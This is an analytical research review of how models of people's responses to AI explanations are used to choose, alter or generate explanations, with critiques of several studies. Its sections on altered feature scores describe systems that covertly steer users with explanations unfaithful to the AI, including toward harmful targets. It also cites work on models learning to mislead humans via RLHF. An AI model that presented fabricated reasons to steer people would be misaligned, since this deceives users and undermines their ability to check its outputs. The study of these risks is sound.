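A reasoning model specifies what people do with each score, so it can predict the effect of adding four more features to the screen, which a regression with one input for "importance scores" and another for "attributions" can't do. In simulations with CoAX, adding features made guesses less accurate without an explanation and more accurate with attributions. The researchers present these results as hypotheses, and no one seems to have tested them on people.

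A model of how people reason with an explanation can also help a designer decide what to fix. If people ignore importance scores, a tutorial might help, but if they forget whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction, the designer should display that information. A regression that correctly predicts low accuracy in both cases doesn't show which problem is the cause.

Research on choices between gambles offers some evidence that such assumptions can help. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report a contest to predict how often people would choose each of two gambles in 60 new problems. The winning entry, out of 20, was a machine-learning model that used the predictions of a psychological theory as an input. An entry based on the theory alone came second and was not significantly worse, while the only entry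 without any theory came 16th.

That theory had already predicted choices well in an earlier contest, and nothing comparable exists for explanations. Theory also seems to help less when the options are described in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried several ways of building the same theory into its models, but models without it predicted better. Many explanations are now text, so this result may be more relevant than the one from the contest.

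The benefit of theory may be greatest when the cases are new. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared economic models with flexible algorithms at predicting the value people put on gambles. The algorithms were slightly better within most groups of participants, but when the researchers fitted the models to some groups and tested them on others, the algorithms' worst errors were much larger than the economic models'. The difference almost disappeared when every group had judged the same gambles. If the same is true of explanations, a reasoning model should be most useful for an explanation unlike those in the data, which is also when a designer most needs a prediction.

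Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes measures that could test this. One is completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a simple rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the simple rule} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

If the simple rule is to predict no effect, Yang and colleagues' theory has a completeness of roughly 40% to 47%, depending on how much of the error is sampling noise. The papers on CoAX and CoXAM don't report the errors needed to calculate completeness for individual explanations.

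Liang also recommends measuring restrictiveness, which is how much behaviour a model rules out. For CoAX, a researcher could shuffle each person's answers and refit the model. If it fits the shuffled answers nearly as well as the real ones, its low log loss comes mostly from its flexibility.

The most informative experiment would use cases where the strategies lead to different answers. A researcher could choose wines for which adding up the scores points to Type 2, while the remembered wines with similar salient features were all Type 1. The researcher would fit CoAX and a regression to the participants' earlier answers, publish both models' predictions, and then show the participants the new wines with and without the scores. Half the participants would judge the quality of the wine themselves instead of guessing the AI's output, so that the experiment also measures decisions.

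## Using predictions to choose or alter an explanation

A designer can also use a response model in reverse, trying many explanations on it and showing people the one with the best predicted result:

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \sum_a P(a \mid x, e, u)\, v(a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is how much the designer values choice $a$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of explanations that the system may show. The designer has to specify both before using the response model to choose an explanation.

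### What to aim for and what to allow

The simplest target is agreement with the AI, where $v$ is 1 for the recommended choice and 0 for any other. A better target is a correct decision, but nobody knows the correct decision at the time, so $v(a)$ has to be the estimated probability that $a$ is correct. For a yes-or-no decision, this changes less than one might expect. If the recommendation has a probability $c$ of being right and people follow it with probability $f$, they decide correctly with probability

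$$cf + (1-c)(1-f) = (1-c) + (2c-1)f$$

Whenever $c$ is above 0.5, expected accuracy rises with $f$, so the best explanation for accuracy is also the most persuasive one. Choosing for accuracy differs from choosing for persuasion only if people have information about the case that the system lacks, or if the system has a separate estimate of whether the AI is right.

Two of the experiments below combine the AI's prediction with a model's prediction of how people would judge the case without help. Suppose the AI gives "yes" a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2. People would probably say no, and their unaided answers are right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 3 to 7 for yes. If the AI's errors and people's errors are independent, multiplying the odds gives 9 to 14, or a 39% chance of yes. The target decision is then "no", and the system looks for an explanation that leads people to reject the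 AI's recommendation.

A third target is learning, which means that people later make better decisions without help. Designers have to choose how to measure it. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), a study of an online tutoring system, considers both whether students get a question right on their next attempt and how well they do in the whole practice session.

A system can choose from a list of ready-made explanations or use any possible set of feature scores. Each explanation on the list can be a genuine output of a method such as SHAP, although showing only some of them can still mislead people by omission. If the system is allowed to alter the scores, the designer needs to add a constraint that keeps them true to the AI. One option is LIME's standard, which requires a simple model built from the scores to match the AI's outputs on slightly altered copies of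 the case.

### Choosing among 512 combinations

*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) presents X-Selector, a system built for a stock-trading game. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days. Each day they saw a price chart and entered an order. They then saw an AI's probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, along with some explanations. After that, they could change the order.

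Each day had nine explanations. Three were heatmaps showing which parts of the chart counted towards each outcome, and six were sentences written by GPT-4V, two in support of each outcome. The system could show or hide each one, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. A separate program, trained to make money from the AI's forecasts, set a target order that participants never saw. X-Selector predicted the order participants would place with each combination and showed the combination whose predicted order was closest to the target.

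The response model's first version nearly always predicted that people would keep their original order, because they usually did. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore split the prediction into the chance that a person changes the order and the size of the change if there is one. In cross-validation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with what people did. Fukuchi and Yamada don't specify whether that figure is for final orders or for changes to them.

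The researchers ran the game on two periods of the share's history. The AI was right on 75% of days in the first and 33% in the second, which is no better than chance. They compared X-Selector with showing all nine explanations and with showing only those for the AI's most likely outcome.

In the high-accuracy period, X-Selector brought people's orders closer to the hidden target, and its users ended with more money than either comparison group. In the low-accuracy period, it didn't bring orders closer to the target, and people did best when they saw all nine explanations. One would expect this from a system that aims for agreement. The designer also needs to know in advance how accurate the AI will be, which is hard to predict for the stock market.

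Even the positive result is tentative. Each group had about 40 people or fewer, the comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference in earnings. Everyone in a period also traded the same share over the same days, so a few large price moves could decide the ranking. X-Selector was behind until day 16, when the price fell steeply. Its response model takes the day as an input and was trained on data from people who had traded on those same days, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works on a new day.

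### Choosing one comment at a time

*From Text to Trust* provides better evidence because Li and colleagues tested their system on new cases. The system chose among GPT-4's comments on the features of each case. In a first experiment, neither showing all the comments nor showing them in random order significantly improved accuracy. The researchers then chose which comments to show using their response model, which tracks a person's view as a hidden state.

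The target was the combined decision described above. The value of a comment is the logarithm of how much it multiplies the probability of the target decision:

$$U = \ln \frac{P(\text{target after the comment})}{P(\text{target before it})}$$

A comment's value is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. A comment that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 has a value of 0.18, and a second comment that raises it to 0.66 adds 0.10. The total, 0.28, is the logarithm of 0.66 divided by 0.50. Because the values add up this way, the system can compare whole sequences of comments, and it may choose a comment that does little by itself but makes the next more effective. After each comment, the system uses the person's reaction to update its estimate of their state. It stops when it expects no further gain.

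The test had 447 participants for income predictions and 397 for predictions of reoffending, split among six groups. People who saw the selected comments were significantly more accurate than those who saw comments in random order or in order of their features' LIME scores. They also relied significantly less on wrong recommendations than every other group that had the AI's help. They saw fewer comments than the random-order group, about 3 per case compared with 4.9 for income, and 2.5 compared with 4.7 for reoffending. In a follow-up with 50 people per group, all groups saw the same number of comments, and people who saw the selected ones were again more accurate, so the benefit doesn't come only from showing people less.

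Compared with the recommendation alone, selected comments significantly raised accuracy on income, but the paper reports no significant gain on reoffending. On reoffending, the system may mostly have avoided the harm that badly chosen comments do.

GPT-4 wrote every comment to support the AI, so the system had no arguments against the AI's recommendations. To get people to reject one, it could only choose supporting comments that the response model predicted would backfire, perhaps because they were weak. This may well lead to better decisions, but it is an odd way to tell people that the AI is probably wrong.

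### Learning which help to show to whom

A system can also choose the form of help instead of its content. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had people choose the better of two sets of exercises for fictional people such as Daniel, an obese 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The AI could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on request.

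The researchers first collected data from 142 people, each of whom made 24 decisions with randomly assigned forms of help. They sorted the decisions into 64 situations according to five facts: which consideration settled the answer (such as safety or the person's goal), whether the AI was right, how the participant had done on similar questions, how much they knew at the start, and whether their need for cognition was high or low. A method called Q-learning then estimated the value of each form of help in each situation. It repeatedly applies the update

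$$Q(s,h) \leftarrow Q(s,h) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{h'} Q(s',h') - Q(s,h)\big)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $h$ the help, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. The number $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0 and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer. $Q$ then approaches the share of correct answers with that help in that situation, and the system simply shows whatever had the highest share. To maximise learning, they rewarded correct answers to later questions on the same consideration, which people answered without help.

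In two new experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, it also led to better decisions than showing explanations alone or choosing the help at random. In each experiment, one of the two need-for-cognition groups was more accurate than the AI (75% vs. 71.4% in the first, 77% vs. 73.3% in the second). The paper reports both differences as significant, though they are only slightly larger than the 3-point standard errors it gives.

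However, the system had access to whether the AI was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It mostly gave recommendations when they were right and often withheld them when they were wrong. With only two options, a system that can identify a wrong recommendation can also identify the right answer and could just give it.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without help, 90% with help from an AI that is right, and 40% with help from one that is wrong. If the AI is right on 75% of cases, always showing help gives 77.5% correct decisions, and hiding only the wrong recommendations gives 82.5%. A real system has only a probability $c$ that the AI is right. Showing help is better whenever

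$$0.9c + 0.4(1-c) > 0.6$$

which means whenever $c$ is above 0.4. But with two options, a well-calibrated AI is always at least 50% confident in the answer it recommends. The system should therefore never hide the help, and the 5-point gain disappears. If people were right 70% of the time without help, the threshold would be 0.6, and hiding some recommendations would be worthwhile.

Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition did better on the later questions under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but there was no significant difference in the second experiment. People low in need for cognition in the second experiment learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations and explanations together, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. A designer who wants both learning and accuracy may therefore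 have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

There is also little evidence that the accuracy policy needed information about personality. The help it chose for people high and low in need for cognition didn't differ significantly (p = 0.10). The main difference was that when the AI was wrong, the policy sometimes offered help on request to people low in the trait, while the others mostly got none. This may be because people low in the trait asked for the help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was almost the same as giving no help.

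### Keeping a model of the listener

In a longer exchange, the system can learn about a person from their reactions. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) describes a program that explains the board game Quarto while estimating the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. After each statement, the listener can click a positive or negative symbol, type a question or do nothing. The program updates its estimates with Bayes' rule and then decides whether to introduce a new fact, go over an old one or answer a question.

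It also decides how to put each fact. If $E$ is the estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and $k$ is the complexity of the fact, the program assumes that the listener's initial understanding will be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{0.5E}{k}\Big) \text{ after a plain statement}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{E^2}{k}\Big) \text{ after a comparison with another game}$$

The comparison is better when $E^2$ is greater than $0.5E$, so the program favours comparisons once expertise passes 0.5.

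Robrecht and colleagues tested the program only on simulated listeners. The explanation took about 135 steps for the most knowledgeable listener and 482 for the slowest, and experts got more comparisons. These results confirm that the program adapts as designed. But the researchers chose the formulas themselves, so the test can't show that experts understand comparisons better.

Silent listeners are a particular problem because the program takes positive reactions as a sign of expertise. When a simulated listener gave few reactions, the program's estimate of their expertise recovered only slowly after they began to understand more. Real people may often be quiet. In an earlier study with a similar program, listeners typed questions or comments after at most about 10% of statements, while people listening to another person did so after up to 60%.

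*Mind the Prompt* (2026) presents COMPASS, which adapts explanations of an AI's plans based on whether users accept or reject the explanations. In one example, a non-expert gets a casual summary, while an AI expert who has rejected several explanations gets detailed technical steps. But the experiments with ratings showed that people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so a system that aims for acceptance would need a separate test of what users do afterward.

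A different approach is to estimate what the person doesn't know. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. If the owner asks why, "it has to stay cool" is true but useless, because the owner already knows it. The useful fact may be that the cake doesn't fit in the fridge, or that it is colder outside than the owner thinks. The paper proposes that the robot use its memory of earlier conversations to pick the fact most likely to be new, but doesn't test this with users. Aiming to tell the owner something new is attractive because the robot doesn't need to have a decision in mind for the owner.

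### Altering the scores

Li and Yin had a program alter the feature scores rather than only select an explanation. Their response model is a small neural network with four inputs: the case, the AI's recommendation, the scores, and each feature multiplied by its score. The product acts like the interaction term in a logistic regression. To give the model more varied training data, they showed some people LIME or SHAP scores with random parts hidden or exaggerated.

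The program starts with random scores and repeatedly adjusts them to make the target decision more likely according to the response model. In the helpful version, the target again combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of people's unaided judgement. The table compares the results with those for ordinary LIME and SHAP scores.

| Task | People used to fit the response model | Response model's accuracy | People who saw helpful altered scores | People's accuracy with altered scores |
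|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 78 | 74% | 77 | Significantly higher |
| Reoffending within two years | 80 | 79% | 84 | Significantly higher |
| Bias in a text | 72 | 65% | 69 | Significantly higher |
| Toxic content in a text | 42 | 76% | 46 | No significant difference |

People were already right more than 80% of the time on toxic content, which left less room for improvement. The method worked on biased texts even though the response model mispredicted about a third of the decisions there. A model can mispredict many individual decisions and still correctly identify which scores push people towards yes.

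In a separate test with a harmful target, altered scores made decisions significantly less fair between groups in three of the four tasks, with weaker evidence in the fourth. People's ratings of the altered and ordinary scores for transparency, usefulness and trust didn't differ significantly in either test.

The altered scores were always compared with other explanations, so these results don't show how much the altered scores would add to the recommendation alone. In tasks where ordinary scores mislead people, part of the gain could come from removing those scores.

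### Do altered scores still explain anything?

The only constraint on the altered scores was that their total had to support the AI's recommendation. Suppose the AI predicts a high income, and SHAP gives education a score of +0.4, working hours +0.3 and age −0.1. Scores of −0.3 for education, −0.2 for hours and +0.6 for age would also be allowed, because they add up to +0.1. From these scores, a reader would wrongly conclude that the AI relied on age and counted education against the person.

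The program starts from random numbers and never queries the AI model. The altered scores are explanations only because the screen presents them as the AI's reasons. They can't reliably be used to check the AI for discrimination or to advise an applicant on what to change.

An ordinary explanation adds no information for an ideal reasoner who already has the case and the AI's output. Altered scores do add some, because they depend on the target decision and so can reveal whether the system expects the recommendation to be wrong. People may have become more accurate because the scores indirectly gave them this second opinion.

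If so, the system could state the second opinion openly, for example by saying that people usually judge cases like this one differently and that the combined evidence favours "no". Neither Li and Yin nor *From Text to Trust* included a group that saw the combined decision, so it isn't clear that disguising the second opinion as an explanation has any advantage.

### Informing instead of steering

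Predictions can also help a system inform people without covertly steering them. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a response model to predict what people would choose without help, then explained why the AI suggested something else. In one example, Natalie is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The screen shows that many people would choose resistance training, while the AI suggests pilates. The explanation given is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It omits everything on which the two are equal.

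Among the experiment's 628 participants, those who saw these explanations improved more at making the decisions alone than those who saw ordinary explanations, which listed all the reasons for the AI's choice. They were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. To test whether the prediction mattered, the researchers also contrasted the AI's choice with a random alternative. People learned less from the random contrast, but the difference was only marginally significant, so much of the benefit might come from comparing the AI's choice with any alternative.

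People learned about as much when the system asked for their own choice first and contrasted the AI's choice with it as when the system predicted their choice. But they felt less competent and less in control when they were asked. The prediction therefore seems useful mainly because the system doesn't have to ask.

This system also tries to change people's minds, but unlike steering, it takes the explanation's content from the actual differences between the options in the AI's model. The response model determines only which differences to discuss, and the reader can see both options and dispute the comparison. With altered scores, the content itself depends on what will persuade the reader.

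There is a reasonable case for benign steering. No presentation is neutral, since even the choice between highlights and a bar chart affects how often people switch. If some effect is unavoidable, it seems better to choose one that leads to good decisions than to leave it to chance. Fukuchi and Yamada make a similar argument, citing libertarian paternalism, the idea that one may guide people towards better choices if they remain free to choose otherwise. Li and Yin's accuracy gains show that steering can help.

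The case against altering explanations to steer people is stronger when the altered content is false. The freedom to reject an explanation is worth less if people can't tell that someone has altered it, and the ratings suggest that they can't. If the combined decision that the system steers people toward is wrong, the system pushes them away from a correct answer and gives them false reasons for the wrong one. Someone could also use the same response model to steer people toward a harmful decision as easily as a helpful one.

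Steering people's decisions may also stop working once they know about it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) analyses an algorithm that adjusts its recommendations to influence a person's decision. It shows that when the person understands this and responds strategically, the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the ideal decision.

In a standard example of such a game, the right decision for the person is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the algorithm's target is 0.1 higher than the right decision. If the person believed exact recommendations, the algorithm would exaggerate, so the person learns to discount them. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the algorithm can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The person then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right decision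 is exactly 0.3, the algorithm's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Explanations can convey more than a single number, but the same loss of credibility could affect them.

Li and Yin propose securing the records of how people respond to AI, ensuring that explanations are benign, and teaching users how to interpret them. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general assumptions, an algorithm can learn how a person responds from past interactions in which all its recommendations were truthful, so securing the records matters. Teaching users seems less promising if the altered scores look just like real ones.

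A more helpful rule would require every score to pass a test of faithfulness to the AI and let the response model choose only among explanations that pass. The company could also tell users what the system is optimising and keep the ordinary explanation available. Auditors could then compare decisions made with the selected and the ordinary explanations, separately for each affected group.

### Why the best prediction promises too much

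Choosing the explanation with the highest predicted effect tends to select an overestimate, even when the target is good. Suppose eight explanations have the same true effect, and the errors in their predicted effects are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The designer will choose the explanation with the largest error in its favour.

Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that one error is less than $z$ standard deviations above zero. The probability that all eight are is $\Phi(z)^8$, which reaches 50% at $z = 1.39$. Half the time, then, the largest error is more than 6.9 points. Its average is

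$$5 \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 8\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^7\,dz \;\approx\; 5 \times 1.42 \;=\; 7.1 \text{ points}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. The designer expects a gain of about 7 points over a typical explanation, and the real gain is zero.

When the explanations do differ, choosing the best prediction helps, but by less than it promises. If the true effects vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the promised gain that is real is, on average,

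$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

| Standard deviation of the true effects, in points | Promised gain from the best of eight | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 12.7 |

The false gain increases with the number of candidates. It would be about 15 points with 512 equally good candidates and independent errors. X-Selector's combinations share explanations, so their errors are correlated and the false gain would be smaller.

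In the exercise experiment, 142 participants made 3,408 decisions with the help they were assigned, across 64 situations and four forms of help. Each combination of situation and form of help had about 13 decisions, so its estimated accuracy had a standard error of about 13 points. If all four forms were equally good in a situation, the one with the highest estimated accuracy would on average seem about 13 points better than it was. Buçinca and colleagues avoided reporting this false gain by testing their policies on new people.

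Altering scores is riskier, because the program searches an unlimited number of candidates. It moves towards whatever scores the response model rates highly, including scores unlike any that people saw during data collection. The model's errors may be much larger on those scores. Shu and colleagues face a similar risk, because they train a language model to write explanations that their response model rates highly.

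To avoid overstating the gain from an explanation, a designer can shrink each prediction towards the average of the candidates. If the true effects and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation, this means halving each prediction's distance from the average. Shrinking doesn't change which explanation comes first when all the predictions are equally reliable, but it can when they aren't. A prediction of 12 points above average based on a few decisions may shrink to 3, while one of 8 points based on many decisions may shrink only to 6.

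The designer still needs a new experiment that compares the chosen explanation with a stated alternative. Reusing the decisions that led to the choice would repeat the chance errors that favoured the chosen explanation. Checking the response model's calibration on ordinary explanations isn't enough either, because its errors are most likely to be large and favourable for the chosen ones.

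## Training a language model to write explanations that improve decisions

A response model can help write new explanations as well as choose between existing ones. Shu and colleagues used their response model to train a language model, rewarding it for hints that the response model predicted were likely to lead readers to the right answer. They then tested the new hints on people and compared the results with the predictions, which shows how accurate the predictions remained after the language model had been trained to maximize them.

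### The texts and the first hints

The human texts were Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5.4 summarised each post, then used the summary to write a new casual post about as long as the original. The researchers instructed it to avoid some familiar signs of AI writing, such as bullet points and frequent em dashes. They used 60% of the resulting 4,520 texts to fit the response model, 25% to train the hint writer and 15% for the final test.

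Each hint was a list of two to six points beginning "Look for", with no verdict on whether a human or an AI wrote the text. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a hint from the text alone, and the researchers kept the two that differed most. Readers learned the right answer after each decision. With these first hints, they answered "human" for 61.2% of the human texts and 58.8% of the AI texts, so they could barely tell them apart.

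### A response model with a language model inside

The 21,263 decisions came to about four for each pairing of text and hint, so training a whole language model on them would risk overfitting. The researchers instead left Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, unchanged and trained only five small neural networks on the decisions. Qwen's final layer represents the text and hint as a list of 5,120 numbers. Each small network turns this list into a probability that a person will answer "AI", and the response model averages the five probabilities.

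Separate evidence suggests that such lists contain information about people. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang found that language models' internal representations matched the distribution of human opinions 52% to 66% better than the models' answers did.

The response model's scores on held-out texts, given earlier, look poor partly because results from groups of four readers are noisy. The model picked the better of two hints 64.1% of the time. If one hint led 60% of readers to the right answer and the other 40%, a model that always picked the truly better hint would still score only 71%. With true rates of 55% and 45%, it would score 61%. The model's average error of 0.21 on the difference between two hints may also be close to the lowest possible. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.21 if each reader had an 80% chance of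 giving a particular answer, whichever hint they saw.

### From predictions to a reward

The hint writer was a second copy of Qwen 3.6. For each hint $e$ it wrote about a text $x$, the reward, including penalties, was in effect

$$r = \ln P(\text{correct answer} \mid x, e) \;-\; 0.04 \ln \frac{\pi(e \mid x)}{\pi_0(e \mid x)} \;-\; 0.001 \times \text{length}$$

The first term is the logarithm of the response model's predicted chance of a correct answer. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.69, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12. When training compares hints for the same text, the logarithm therefore gives the largest penalty to those that would probably mislead readers.

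The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the hint, and $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original Qwen. If the hint has become 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.18, which cancels the benefit of raising predicted accuracy from 50% to 60%. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange wordings that happen to score highly under the response model. The last term penalizes long hints by 0.1 for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

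The reward depends on who wrote the text, but the hint writer is given only the text. To earn a high reward, it has to infer who wrote it and write a hint that leads readers to the same conclusion.

The training method, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In one update, the model writes eight hints for the same text, and the response model scores them. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each hint's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes hints with positive results more likely and the others less likely, and limits how much one update can change the hint-writing model.

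Suppose, ignoring the penalties, that four hints have a predicted accuracy of 60% and four have 40%. The better four get a score of +1 and the others −1. The scores would be the same if the predictions were 51% and 50%, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Small errors in the response model can therefore change the scores a lot when all eight hints are about equally good.

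### The final test

The final experiment had 1,277 participants, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts. Each person saw either one kind of hint throughout or no hints. The table gives estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and texts.

| Shown with the text | People | Correct on human texts | Correct on AI texts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
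| Nothing | 81 | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Hints from untrained Qwen | 60 | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| Hints from untrained Qwen, given examples of good and bad hints | 38 | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Hints trained on people's preferences | 97 | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Hints from Qwen trained to judge the texts itself | 326 | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Hints trained on synthetic decisions | 350 | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
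| Hints trained on human decisions | 325 | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Hints trained on human decisions raised readers' accuracy by 13.6 percentage points compared with the text alone. The 95% interval was 62.2% to 65.3% with these hints and 47.6% to 52.8% without any. The improvement was larger on AI texts than on human texts, and on AI texts no other hints raised accuracy above 50%. The untrained and preference-trained hints raised accuracy only on human texts, as one would expect if they mostly made readers more likely to answer "human".

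The comparison with no hints is less reliable than these intervals suggest. The researchers assigned people at random, but they didn't run all seven conditions at the same time, so some groups may have drawn on different visitors. People could also stop whenever they liked. Those without hints judged 18 texts each on average, compared with 12 for those with the best hints, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. The three largest groups are similar in size and made 10 to 12 decisions per person, so the comparisons among them are probably more reliable. In those comparisons, the best hints still have an advantage of more than 8 points.

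The participants were unpaid volunteers who chose to test how well they could spot AI writing. The study's public page, *AI or Human?* from Northwestern University, is open to any adult and collects data anonymously. Shu and colleagues recorded no demographic information, so they can't tell whether the hints worked better for some groups than others.

### What the training changed

The same phrase can be used as evidence that a person or an AI wrote a text. For example, one AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint that calls this phrase a neatly balanced contrast suggests AI, while one that calls it informal, emotional language suggests a person. GPT-5.4 classified 81.4% of the best hints for AI texts as pointing towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

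In the first stage, readers were right about AI texts 65.3% of the time when the hint pointed towards AI and 37.3% when it pointed towards a human author. If the new hints worked equally well in each direction, readers' expected accuracy on AI texts would be

$$0.814 \times 65.3\% + 0.186 \times 37.3\% = 60.1\%$$

The observed figure was 60.8%, so nearly all the improvement on AI texts could come from pointing readers in the right direction more often, with little or none from better descriptions of what to notice. This calculation is rough because the first hints that pointed towards AI may have accompanied texts that were easier to recognise.

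It also suggests that the hints work largely as indirect recommendations. Shu and colleagues left out explicit verdicts so that readers wouldn't simply adopt the AI's view, but readers can infer much of that view from a hint that clearly favours one answer. The experiment needed a group that saw only the AI's verdict. When the researchers trained Qwen to judge the texts itself, it was right 85.6% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have done far better than the readers with hints, though real readers wouldn't always copy them. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, a bare label from a similarly accurate AI raised people's accuracy by about 11 points, not much less than the trained hints did here.

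Misleading hints could do harm. The first-stage figure of 37.3% is lower than the 45.4% that people achieved on AI texts without hints. The paper doesn't report how often the trained hints misled people, which anyone planning to use them would need to know.

### Why the other training targets did worse

For the preference-trained hints, 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between two hints for the same text. The researchers used these choices to fit a model that scores each hint. The larger the gap between two hints' scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. After the language model was trained on these scores, people preferred its new hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but the new hints raised accuracy by only about 4 points over the text alone.

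This is because people couldn't tell which hint was right, so their choices contained almost no information about it. When two hints for an AI-written text pointed in opposite directions, people chose the one pointing towards AI 50.8% of the time. But they chose the longer hint 58.7% of the time when it had at least 50 more words.

Training a model to be right doesn't ensure that its explanations improve people's decisions either. Qwen was 85.6% accurate on its own, but people who read its hints were only 54.7% accurate. An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), rewarded a model only for answering questions correctly. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

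The researchers also trained hints on synthetic decisions to test whether a language model can replace the 2,452 volunteers. Qwen made the same number of decisions, with the same kind of hints, and the researchers repeated the rest of the procedure. Qwen was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. Shu and colleagues suggest that Qwen can already recognise AI writing. If so, it often answers correctly regardless of the hint, and its decisions reveal little about which hints help a reader who can't recognise AI writing.

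The response model fitted to Qwen's decisions had a log loss of 0.15, much better than the 0.57 for the model fitted to human decisions. The score was better only because Qwen is easier to predict than people are, so a designer who chose between the models by log loss would have picked the wrong one.

The test also put simulated participants in general at a disadvantage. The paper describes Qwen as acting as a human decision-maker, but the published prompt is just an instruction to decide whether an AI or a human wrote the text, with no mention of typical readers or their mistakes. Asking Qwen what share of ordinary readers would answer "AI", perhaps with a few hundred real decisions as examples, might produce more realistic data.

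A separate experiment supports the use of human data. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained writing assistants through conversations with simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants' responses. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing language model to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no detectable gain. For the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%. In automated tests, using a larger simulator significantly helped only when it had been trained on real messages. However, the human comparison measured preferences, which can reveal little about decisions, as the preference-trained hints show.

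### The predicted gain was about twice the real one

The final test also shows how well the response model predicted decisions made with hints unlike those in its training data. The table gives raw accuracy, which differs slightly from the estimates above.

| Hints trained on | Predicted correct | Actually correct | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% | +7.5 |
| Synthetic decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0.0 |
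| Qwen's own correct answers | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 |
| People's preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 |

The response model correctly ranked the hints trained on human decisions first, but it overestimated their advantage. It predicted a 16.1-point advantage over the synthetic-decision hints, and the actual advantage was 8.6 points. Over the other two sets, it predicted advantages of 22.8 and 19.8 points, and the actual advantages were 9.0 and 9.4.

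Shu and colleagues emphasise a different figure. The response model's predictions of the share of "human" answers were off by 4.5 points on average, taking human and AI texts separately for each of the four methods. Assuming that people would answer as they had in the first stage gives an error of only 5.7 points. Without the hints trained on human decisions, the two errors are nearly equal, at 3.5 and 3.4 points. The response model's main success was therefore predicting that these hints, which it favoured, would help a lot.

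We would expect this shortfall from the selection bias described earlier, because training searches for hints with high predictions, and some of those predictions are high by mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends isolating the error that training adds by subtracting the gap between predicted and actual results for the untrained model. The published results don't include a prediction for untrained Qwen's hints. But the predictions for the other three sets were correct or too low, so training may have added more than 7.5 points of error.

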